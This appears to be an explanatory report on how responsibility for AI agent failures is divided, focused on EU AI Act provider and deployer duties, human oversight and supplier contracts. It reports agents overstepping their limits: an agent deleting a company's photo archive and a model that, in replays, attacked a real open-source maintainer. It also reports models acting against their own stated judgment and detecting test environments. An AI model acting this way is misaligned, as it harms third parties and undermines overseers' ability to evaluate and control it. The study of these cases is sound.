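The figures from the early replays show why such numbers can't be turned into percentages of responsibility. With Mythos 5 and an open connection, the attack began in 83% of replays. Closing the connection would have removed all 83 points, because the agent could not have reached a real maintainer without it. Replacing the model with a newer one would have removed at least 70, since the newer models began the attack in at most 13% of replays. The two reductions add up to at least 153 points, more than the original 83, because the attack needed both the connection and a model likely to misuse it. Each party can therefore truthfully say that the other could have prevented most of the attacks alone.

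More modestly, replay can help rule a setting out as a cause or keep it under consideration. In the photo company's case, it could answer the open question of whether the original cap of 25 steps would have saved the pictures. Engineers could run the storage job a hundred times on a copy of the archive with the cap at 25. If the photographs survived in 90 of those runs and in almost none with the cap at 500, the company could hardly argue that raising the cap was harmless. If the agent emptied the archive within 25 steps nearly every time, the engineers could rule out the higher cap as a cause.

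The approval setting is harder to test because a replay has to include the employee. The result depends on whether the simulated employee refuses the deletions or clicks through, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Nothing in the software shows which to assume, and each side's expert would choose a different assumption.

Whoever runs the replay also decides what to vary. In the experiments in the table, AISI and Anthropic changed what the model knew or which model was running. They did not, for example, vary the level of monitoring or repeat the run with the cyber filters on. That was reasonable for a study of the model's behaviour, and AISI had already dealt with its own settings in August. In a dispute over money, a party running the replay could vary only its opponent's choices. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

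Few businesses could repeat the exercise anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full reasoning and the cooperation of the company that made Mythos 5. The photo company would need a saved copy of the run, which its framework might not have kept, and continued access to the same version of the model, which belongs to another firm. It may get neither unless a court orders disclosure. The method is also becoming less reliable as models improve. An agent that detects that it is in a reconstruction may behave differently from the one that caused the accident. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replays because the model too often detected that its surroundings were simulated. In the 100 scenarios, Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

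A business cannot rely on asking an agent how it would behave. As Järviniemi and colleagues added evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where, if asked, they would say that attacking did harm. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that AISI could not establish whether the model's stated reasons led to its conduct or merely justified a course it was already on. A business that asks its agent "would you ever delete customer files?" and keeps the reassuring answer has learned little about the agent and done little to show that it took care.

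Even a flawless replay would establish only what caused the failure. Because it is run afterwards by people who know the outcome, it cannot show what a party could have foreseen or how burdensome a different choice would have been. Ordinary documents are often better evidence of these, such as a bug report the builder ignored, a warning in the manual, or news coverage of an accident at another firm. Before July 2025, a platform vendor might have argued that nobody expected an agent to wipe a live database during a freeze. Now that Replit has publicly apologised for such an incident and quickly fixed the problem, that argument is much weaker for any vendor that still gives a development agent access to production data.

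Not every dispute needs a reconstruction. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court could similarly infer fault on Replit's part from a deleted production database, since Replit supplied every part of the system. The inference against any one firm is much weaker when the model, the framework and the permissions came from three different firms.

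## Which duties does the EU AI Act give each party?

The EU's AI Act gives firms duties in advance, whereas courts look for fault after an accident. A firm's duties depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer of an AI system, and on whether that system is high-risk. The current text, dated 27 July 2026, includes the changes in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

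### Library, platform or home-built agent

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Both roles require an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

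A bare framework library may not meet that definition. LangGraph, as downloaded, contains a loop, limits and code for tools but no language model, so it can't infer anything until someone connects one. The European Commission reasons that an agent is usually an AI system because it contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface. That reasoning doesn't cover a library without a model. If the library isn't an AI system, its builder would be neither a provider nor a deployer, only the supplier of a component. However, the definitions don't mention frameworks, and a package that came with a chosen model and a working agent would be harder to classify as a component. Codex and Claude Code are finished agents with a model attached, so OpenAI and Anthropic are their providers.

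The vendor of a hosted agent platform is also a provider, because it supplies a working system under its own name. The customer who writes the mission and runs the agent is a deployer. Whether the platform is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the vendor specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor might therefore hope to avoid the strictest duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether regulators may go beyond a provider's description of its product and consider how customers use it.

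The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a product's intended purpose if the vendor presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A clause forbidding them would not help if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote them. A platform whose website shows an agent shortlisting job candidates would be high-risk even if its terms ruled out hiring. If the vendor excluded hiring throughout its material, a customer who used the product for hiring anyway could become the provider instead. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

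The photo-storage company is both the provider and the deployer of its agent. It connected a downloaded framework to another firm's model, added tools and a mission, and started the agent in its own business. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so the company would have had both roles even if it had hired a contractor to build the agent. It should still count as the provider even if its internal agent carries no name or trademark, because otherwise the system would have no provider, which the legislators are unlikely to have intended.

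### What applies now and what waits until 2027

Holding both roles gives the company very few duties for the agent that deleted the photographs. The Act's main duties, on testing, documentation and oversight, apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment (Annex I). Or its provider can intend it for a listed use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, the justice system or employment (Annex III). Clearing storage space fits neither description, so these duties would not have applied to the agent that destroyed 4,000 customers' pictures, regardless of who had left the approval step off.

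Some rules cover every AI system, including the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes another, from the EU's general market surveillance law, which requires a provider to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company might have had to report its agent under that rule if losing people's personal photographs counts as such a risk.

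The company later plans to have the same agent rank job applicants. That is an Annex III use, so the duties for Annex III systems would apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those duties start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028. Before the Digital Omnibus, the dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

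Under Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to a high-risk system that entered service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the photo company starts ranking applicants in the spring of 2027 and then leaves the design unchanged, it may never have to meet the high-risk duties for that agent.

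Few agents stay unchanged for long, because framework builders and model developers both release new versions often. The definitions don't make clear whether putting a new model inside an old framework is a significant change in design. It presumably is in some cases, because newer models began the attack much less often than Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays.

### The high-risk duties side by side

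The provider's duties mostly concern how the system is built and what evidence exists before it goes live, while the deployer's duties concern how it is used. The table compares them. Its sources are the text of Articles 16 and 27 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the European Commission's *Article 26* page for the deployer's duties, and Schnurr's account of several other articles.

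| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Keeps up a continuous process to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse (Article 9) | Monitors the system in use; suspends it and alerts the provider or distributor and the regulator if following the instructions may still create a risk (Article 26) |
| Data | Checks the quality, relevance and bias of data used for training and testing (Article 10) | Ensures that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26) |
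| Documents | Writes the technical documentation and the instructions for use (Articles 11 and 13) | Follows the instructions (Article 26) |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls (Articles 12 and 16) | Keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so (Article 26) |
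| Performance | Achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declares the accuracy levels (Article 15) | No matching duty |
| Release | Puts the system through a conformity assessment, signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system where required (Article 16) | Public authorities register their use and may not use an unregistered system (Article 26) |
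| Serious incidents | Reports them to the regulator and investigates (Article 73) | Informs the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the regulator (Article 26) |
| People affected | Supplies the information that deployers need for their own assessments (Article 13) | Tells workers before using the system on them, and tells people when it helps to make decisions about them (Article 26); some deployers also assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) |

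Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank applicants does not have to carry one out, but it must tell the applicants that it is using such a system.

When a vendor offers a hosted platform for recruitment, the vendor has the duties in the middle column and the employer has those in the last column. A business that builds its own hiring agent has both sets, which gives it the longest list of duties in the chain even though it may have written less of the software than anyone else. It must produce technical documentation and a conformity assessment for the whole agent, including a loop written by outside developers and a model that belongs to another company.

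### When the approval step is switched off

The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk, so a business can't take its agent out of that class by keeping a person in the loop. On this reading, human oversight is a condition of compliance for systems already in the class.

Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system before release, where technically feasible, identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, an approval step that no setting can remove is a built-in measure, while an instruction such as "have a recruiter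 confirm every rejection" is a measure for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 requires an approval step only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other systems, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand and monitor the system, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state.

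With an agent, those general powers may come close to requiring approval anyway. A recruiter can ignore a ranked list, but nobody can disregard rejections the agent has already emailed, so a person has to be able to step in before they are sent. A step cap is a poor substitute for the stop control because it may end the run when the agent has rejected half of the candidates and not yet looked at the rest.

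If something goes wrong while a high-risk agent's approval step is off, who breached a duty depends largely on how the provider shipped the agent and what it wrote in the instructions.

| How the agent arrived | What the instructions say | The provider's position | The deployer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval off | Switch it on before use | Has left the measure to the deployer, which Article 14 permits if the measure suits the risk | In breach if it left the step off |
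| Approval off | Nothing about approval | Probably in breach, unless other oversight measures were enough | Broke no instruction, but still had to assign competent overseers and monitor the agent |
| Approval on | Keep it on | Has complied, unless it should have expected businesses to switch the step off | In breach if it switched the step off |
| Approval on | The customer may switch it off | Has to justify giving that permission | Followed the instructions, but still had to monitor the agent |
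| The business built the agent itself | Whatever the business wrote for its own staff | The business holds this role | The business holds this role too |

These are readings of the wording. No regulator can have tested them, because the duties do not apply yet.

The third row protects providers less than it appears to. Article 14 covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes predictable human behaviour that departs from a system's intended purpose. So many Claude Code users have turned off permission checks that the provider of a hiring agent could hardly claim it didn't foresee customers removing a tiresome approval prompt. The provider could let only administrators change the setting, or always require approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

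A provider may not be able to meet the duty in the first row by adding one sentence to a manual, because any measure it leaves to the deployer must be appropriate for the deployer to implement. An instruction to approve thousands of separate actions would be hard to defend as appropriate, given that Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts increased. The provider must also supply the system in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. A provider can therefore fall short of its duties even when the approval step was on and an employee clicked "approve".

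A provider could not use automated review in place of human oversight, even where a model is better at catching danger, because Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. In Anthropic's experiment, a second model blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. The provider could still count such a model towards its duty to reduce risks under Article 9.

If the photo company's agent were ranking applicants after December 2027, the company would be in the last row. Although it never opened the approval setting, it would have to decide which oversight measures the agent needed, as the provider, and put competent people in charge of them, as the deployer. If a bare library is not an AI system, the framework builder who set the default for every installation would have no duty under Article 14.

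### Who keeps the logs

Whichever party controls the logs of what each agent did must keep them. On a hosted platform, that is often the vendor. A business that runs the agent on its own machines must keep the logs itself. A deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

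The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for an agent. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in by one of its models, and a business that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the relevant ones. Article 26 also doesn't require a deployer to keep a dated copy of its settings. The logs might show that the agent rejected a candidate without showing whether the approval step was off by default or someone had turned it off. A business that wants to prove which it was must also save its configuration.

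When a business builds its own agent, the harder duty is to make sure logs exist. LangGraph's add-on for saving the steps of a run is normally optional, but in a high-risk system the business, as provider, must attach it.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* lists four sets of obligations, two for providers and two for deployers. Providers must let people know when they are interacting with an AI system and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and when they publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Generative systems on the market before August had until 2 December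 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says that the first of these duties can cover AI agents if they are meant to interact directly with people. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that no notice is needed where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The storage agent did not talk to anyone, so the duty did not apply. If the photo company built an agent to interview candidates by chat, the company would have to make sure that the agent identified itself as AI. If the agent ran on a hosted platform, the vendor would have to build in the notice.

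The rule depends on what the provider intends, but an agent can write to people nobody intended it to contact, as Mythos 5 did with the open-source maintainer. A cautious provider would attach the notice to the email tool, so that every outgoing message carries it.

The European Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50. It approved their content in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, but they apply only once formally adopted in all the EU's languages. The Article 50 duties do not depend on that adoption to take effect.

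### The written agreement with suppliers

A provider that assembles a high-risk agent from other firms' parts cannot document or test it without their help. Article 25(4), on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, therefore requires the provider and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for the agent to agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. This assistance must be enough, by the generally acknowledged state of the art, for the provider to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers that publish tools and components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence are exempt. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

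For a hiring agent, the photo company would need such an agreement with the model developer and with the maker of any commercial tool it connected, but not with the open-source framework project. Schnurr notes that the Act creates no separate duty for suppliers to help investigate a serious incident, so the provider can count on their help only as far as Article 25(4) covers it. The company would therefore benefit from agreements that cover more than documentation. For example, it would need access to the exact model version that was running to replay a failed run, and it would do better to settle that access at the start. A small customer may, however, have little power to get it from a large model developer.

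In a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr argues that the scheme is hard to apply when an agent uses outside services while it runs. An agent may query a search engine or another company's website in the middle of a task, and the results can change what it does next. The agent's provider is unlikely to get a signed agreement from every such service. The service's operator may not even know that a high-risk system is using it, because the connection is made only at run time. The open-source exemption rarely helps, since a website that is free for anyone to use is seldom under an open-source licence.

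Agents made up of several agents involve more suppliers. Schnurr's example is an AI financial adviser that combines a data analyst, a trading analyst, an execution agent and a risk evaluator, each of which may run on its own model. The firm that deploys the adviser may not know who supplied every part. The parts can also behave differently together than they do separately, so each supplier's assurances about its own part would not amount to an assessment of the whole adviser.

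Read literally, Article 25(4) requires a direct agreement between the provider and each supplier. Schnurr proposes instead that information pass along existing contracts, so that the provider deals with the firms it buys from and each of those firms gets what it needs from its own suppliers. He finds some support in recital 88 of the Act's preamble, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". He concedes that the Act largely doesn't cover relationships further up the chain, where information sharing would depend entirely on what the suppliers had agreed among themselves.

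He would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could exclude high-risk uses in its terms, but could not rely on that exclusion if it had marketed its product for such uses or knowingly accepted one. He fears that without such a limit, rules meant for a few sensitive systems would extend to ordinary web services, and suppliers would face many speculative requests.

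That is a sensible way to keep the burden proportionate, and firms will probably do it anyway. But the provider still owes the same accuracy, robustness and risk management, whether or not the search engine's operator has signed anything. Large suppliers gain from a narrow reading, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity, however, and the members bear no responsibility for his conclusions.

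A provider can reduce the problem by limiting the agent to a fixed list of services. The provider then knows whom to approach and can leave out any service that refuses. The agent can do less as a result, and a tool server that changes its offerings during a run could bypass the list unless the framework blocks additions.

### Do two roles fit an agent made of many parts?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's structure suits agents at all. They think it rests on three tacit assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and people can divide responsibility for it between distinct roles. Services that an agent finds at run time undermine the first assumption, and the AI Security Institute's outdated judgment about its open internet connection is a counterexample to the second.

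Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. Anthropic's experiments in letting Claude run an office vending machine illustrate why this is difficult for agents. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newspaper would have learned very little from an accuracy figure measured in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic could not have measured the system's accuracy at the newspaper without the staff there, who kept finding ways to exploit the machine. Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy and consistency poor measures for agents generally, because many agent tasks have no single correct output. They think robustness is a better measure but difficult to achieve.

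Their broader objection is that the Act relies on providers to disclose what others need to know, which does not solve what they call the problem of many hands, where each firm understands only its own part. Schnurr reports that several earlier writers similarly concluded that the provider of a high-risk system in a complex supply chain cannot fully comply alone. He also cites Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) for the idea of an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see who is involved.

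Besides providers and deployers, the Act has rules for importers, distributors, product manufacturers, developers of general-purpose models and suppliers of components. One firm can hold several roles, so the scheme still works when a business builds its own agent. It also gives a regulator a single firm to pursue for the system as a whole, which is very useful when several companies blame one another. But that firm may have had no part in some of the decisions that mattered. The photo company is both provider and deployer, so the Act clearly assigns it all the duties, but this leaves out the person who decided that deletion should need no approval.

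The European Commission holds that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover agents, so the rules for both apply and agents are not a separate category. This is convincing on coverage, and the critics largely agree that most agents are AI systems. But it doesn't answer their complaint about how the duties are divided once an agent is covered. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety.

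The European Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25 and responsibilities along the value chain, according to its draft guidelines on high-risk classification. The Article 25 guidelines could clarify framework builders' position without new legislation, by explaining when a library that comes with tools, defaults and a suggested model stops being a component and becomes an AI system with its own provider.

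## When does configuring an agent make a business its provider?

A business that buys a finished hiring agent starts out as its deployer, with fewer duties than the provider, but what it does with the agent afterwards can make it the provider. Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's page for that article, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that did not have one.

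### The three triggers

The branding rule applies to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. If a retailer buys a recruitment agent and presents it to applicants under the retailer's own trademark, the retailer becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. The retailer and the vendor can agree by contract that the vendor keeps the provider's obligations. Article 25(1) mentions such agreements only for branding, so a contract probably can't stop a business from becoming the provider when it modifies a system or changes its purpose.

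The modification rule also applies to systems that are already high-risk and remain so after the change. The purpose rule covers systems outside the high-risk class, including general-purpose products. Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026), a companion to his paper on the value chain, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not altered the chat system, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the purpose it chose. A business may become a provider in the same way just by writing a new mission for an agent.

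### What makes a modification substantial

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

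Article 43(4) adds an exception for systems that keep learning while in use. Changes in such a system's performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation.

The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, so it needs a new conformity assessment, and whoever made the change is responsible for it. The CERRE paper explains that under the Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, a firm need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that the change did not affect. The handbook also allows firms to treat software updates as maintenance if the updates don't affect compliance.

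A change counts as a substantial modification relative to the vendor's own assessment, so the same setting can be ordinary use in one product and a substantial modification in another. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how wide a range of configurations to assess. Assessing a wide range takes more work at the start but lets customers change more without becoming providers. If the vendor assesses only a narrow range, it leaves reassessment to any customer who configures the agent outside that range.

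### Settings by layer

The CERRE paper proposes that official guidance sort changes to AI systems into four layers. The table gives an example of each layer, using changes a business might make to a hiring agent it has bought. The last column applies the definition in Article 3(23) and assumes that the vendor's assessment did not foresee the change.

| Layer | Changes the paper lists | Example in a hiring agent | Probable result |
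|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning on other data, new types of input, changes of architecture | The employer connects a different language model | Substantial if accuracy or bias shifts noticeably |
| Tools and prompts | External tools, new data sources, agent scaffolding, system prompts that unlock new capabilities | The employer adds a mailbox so that the agent can send rejections itself | Substantial, because an error now reaches applicants before anyone can correct it |
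| Safeguards and thresholds | Input and output filters, guardrails, safety thresholds | The employer removes a filter that hides applicants' health information | Substantial if the vendor relied on the filter to meet its duties |
| Oversight arrangements | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring, transfers of control between provider and deployer | The employer switches off approval before rejections go out | Substantial, because oversight is itself a requirement |

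An employer that switches off a vendor's approval step breaches the instructions for use and, under the last row, may also become the provider. If it does, it has to design the oversight it removed. A change only in staff is harder to fit into the definition, which refers to a change to an AI system. If the employer replaces a trained recruiter with an untrained one, the software stays the same, and the employer has instead failed in its ordinary duty to assign competent people.

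### The retailer's hiring system

Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. Later the HR department also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The CERRE paper concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification unless the vendor's assessment anticipated them. Promotion is a separate high-risk use in Annex III, so the purpose has changed, and nobody validated the original model on the new data.

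Most changes are smaller than that. If the retailer still uses the system only for outside applicants but extends it to every job it advertises, it stays within the same Annex III use, and Schnurr considers the outcome ambiguous. The Act's wording suggests that this is a new purpose, because Article 3(12) includes the specific context and conditions of use in a system's intended purpose. A system that ranks shop assistants well may be poor at ranking accountants.

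In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the results may shift slightly between demographic groups. The exception for learning systems would apply only if the vendor had planned for this retraining and set limits on its effects.

The vendor may also replace the product's language model with a newer one. Because the vendor made the change, it remains the provider and has to work out whether it needs a new assessment. The retailer has changed nothing, but it chose its cut-off score for the old model, and the same score may now let through a very different group of people.

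### A lower cut-off in the vendor's own interface

In the variant closest to everyday configuration, the HR department uses the vendor's interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, without adding new data or functions. Schnurr notes that this may still change the system's risk profile.

Suppose, for example, that the system gives each applicant a mark out of 100 for skills and another for unbroken employment. The vendor weights them 80% and 20%, and an applicant needs a total of 70 to reach the shortlist. One applicant, who spent two years caring for a parent, has 90 for skills and 40 for employment, for a total of 80. Another has 70 and 90, for a total of 74. Both reach the shortlist, with the carer first. If the employer then weights the two marks equally, the carer's total falls to 65, which is too low for the shortlist, and the other applicant's rises to 80.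 If the employer also lowers the cut-off to 60, the carer is shortlisted again, but in second place.

Whether the employer is now the provider depends first on what the vendor foresaw in its assessment. A vendor should foresee that customers will use the controls it built, but it may have tested only cut-offs between 60 and 80 and shipped a control that runs from 0 to 100. An employer that sets a cut-off within the tested range is just using the product.

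A change outside that range makes the business a provider only if it also affects compliance. New weights that rank people lower if they have cared for relatives could well do that, because they bear on bias and accuracy. A lower cut-off might too. It excludes fewer people, but it gives recruiters more candidates to check, and they may check each one less carefully.

The CERRE paper leaves the case open and lists it among those that official guidance should settle. Schnurr argues that the rule should generally not cover routine changes, since firms might otherwise avoid improving their systems for fear of new compliance work. He suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider requiring a periodic check of the combined effect of small changes, so that they don't add up unnoticed.

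It would be sensible to treat any value that the vendor's interface accepts without warning as foreseen, which would leave the employer a deployer. The vendor knows what it tested and can restrict the control to that range, whereas the employer may never see the full assessment. But a court could disagree, because Article 3(23) refers to the assessment, not the interface. The employer would then have to complete a conformity assessment and technical documentation for a system whose code it has probably never seen. Before changing the weights, it should ask the vendor in writing which settings the assessment covers.

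### The storage agent ranks applicants

The photo-storage company is already the provider of the agent it built, so none of the three triggers is needed to make it one. The new mission puts the agent in the high-risk class. A use that the framework builder never heard about does not make the builder the provider.

The company might hope to use the exemption in Article 6(3), which takes an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for a later assessment. The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Under the guidelines, scoring or ranking people goes beyond a procedural task, and recommending a particular outcome goes beyond preparation. A system never qualifies if it profiles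 people, which includes using their data to predict their performance at work. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment* page gives examples of both high-risk and exempt systems. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A system that only files CVs in a searchable database is exempt, as is one that schedules interviews. The photo company could use its agent for those two jobs without the high-risk duties, but under the draft guidelines it would still have to document why it considers the system exempt and register it.

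### When a vendor's exclusion fails

If the company had instead rented a general-purpose agent platform, the answer would depend on whether the vendor had consistently ruled out its use for hiring. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such an exclusion must be clear, concrete and consistent across the instructions, contracts, usage policy, sales material and technical documentation. The guidelines are strictest where a product's capabilities make a high-risk use feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as is the case for hiring on almost any platform that can read documents and send email.

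A customer that uses the platform for hiring becomes the provider only if the platform's exclusion of hiring holds. If the exclusion fails, hiring was part of the platform's intended purpose from the start, so the customer has not changed that purpose and remains a deployer.

| How the vendor presents the platform | Provider of the hiring agent | What the vendor owes the photo company |
|---|---|---|
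| As a recruitment product | The vendor | The full set of provider's duties |
| As useful for almost anything, without a consistent exclusion | The vendor | The full set of provider's duties |
| As a storage tool, with no mention of hiring | The company | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| As a general tool, with high-risk uses excluded throughout | The company | No cooperation under Article 25(2) |

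Under the second row, the photo company could be running a non-compliant system, because a vendor that believed its exclusion was effective will not have carried out a conformity assessment or written instructions for use in hiring. The vendor might also argue that the purpose rule covers any system that "has not been classified as high-risk", and that it had never classified its platform that way. The company's best reply is that the rule also requires a change of purpose, and the company made none. The draft leaves the initial classification to the provider, supervised by national market surveillance authorities.

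All of this could still change. The Commission published the draft on its page for the guidelines on 19 May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. According to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The guidelines on Article 25 do not seem to have come out yet either, nor do those on substantial modification, which the Commission's notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also promises.

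### Agents that work together

A business could try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a task among several agents. The photo company might have one agent extract facts from CVs, a second score the applicants and a third send invitations. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat the three as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. The first agent would then lose the exemption it could have had on its own. A component would stay outside the system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure the outputs that influence the decision.

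Another passage in the draft excludes from the exemption systems that are part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without requiring a shared high-risk purpose. Read literally, it would deny the exemption to an interview scheduler that only exchanges messages with the scoring agent. The wording is probably just imprecise, but a business that relies on the exemption for part of a larger agent should not assume so until the final text appears.

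Treating linked agents as one system does not settle who its provider is. The CERRE paper illustrates the problem with a hospital that uses four systems from different vendors. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first system's vendor releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Because the vendor planned the update in advance, it is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor validated it on, and it may miss patients who are deteriorating. The risk has changed, although probably no vendor has substantially modified its own product.

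Schnurr asks for guidance on who should be responsible in such cases. The photo company's position is clearer than the hospital's. The company chose the agents, linked them and put the combination into service for its own use, so it is the provider of the whole system. The hospital did something similar when it connected the four products through its clinical information system, and its lawyers might reasonably worry that the same argument makes it a provider too.

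### What the first provider must hand over

When a customer becomes the provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that specific system. It keeps the role for its other customers. Under Article 25(2), which the Digital Omnibus amended, the vendor must then cooperate closely with the new provider. According to the European Commission's text, this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
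- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Before the amendment became law, Schnurr asked for guidance on which documents and what access a vendor should provide. The list answers part of that question, though vendors can still rely on trade secret protection. The item on failure modes could be particularly useful to a business taking over an agent. For example, a customer would struggle to discover alone that an approval setting like the one in OpenClaw covers commands but not file tools.

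A vendor owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Every vendor of a general-purpose platform therefore has a reason to include such a ban, and a customer that ignores it takes on all the provider's duties without the vendor's help. But a vendor that wants to stay out of the high-risk class also has to give up advertising its platform for hiring. The ban shouldn't exempt the vendor of a recruitment product, which is already high-risk, from helping a customer that substantially modifies it.

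The CERRE paper raises the open questions of where a vendor must state its ban on high-risk use and whether it must back the ban with technical safeguards. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, contains no matching exemption. A vendor that banned high-risk use might therefore escape the duty to cooperate but still owe assistance under Article 25(4) if its platform became a component of the customer's hiring agent.

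The vendor may not know that a customer has taken over its role as provider. Schnurr finds no rule that directly requires the customer to tell the vendor, and he doubts that a vendor serving many customers through an automated connection could monitor what they all do. The new provider must register its system in an EU database, but the vendor may learn of the change only when it receives a request for documentation.

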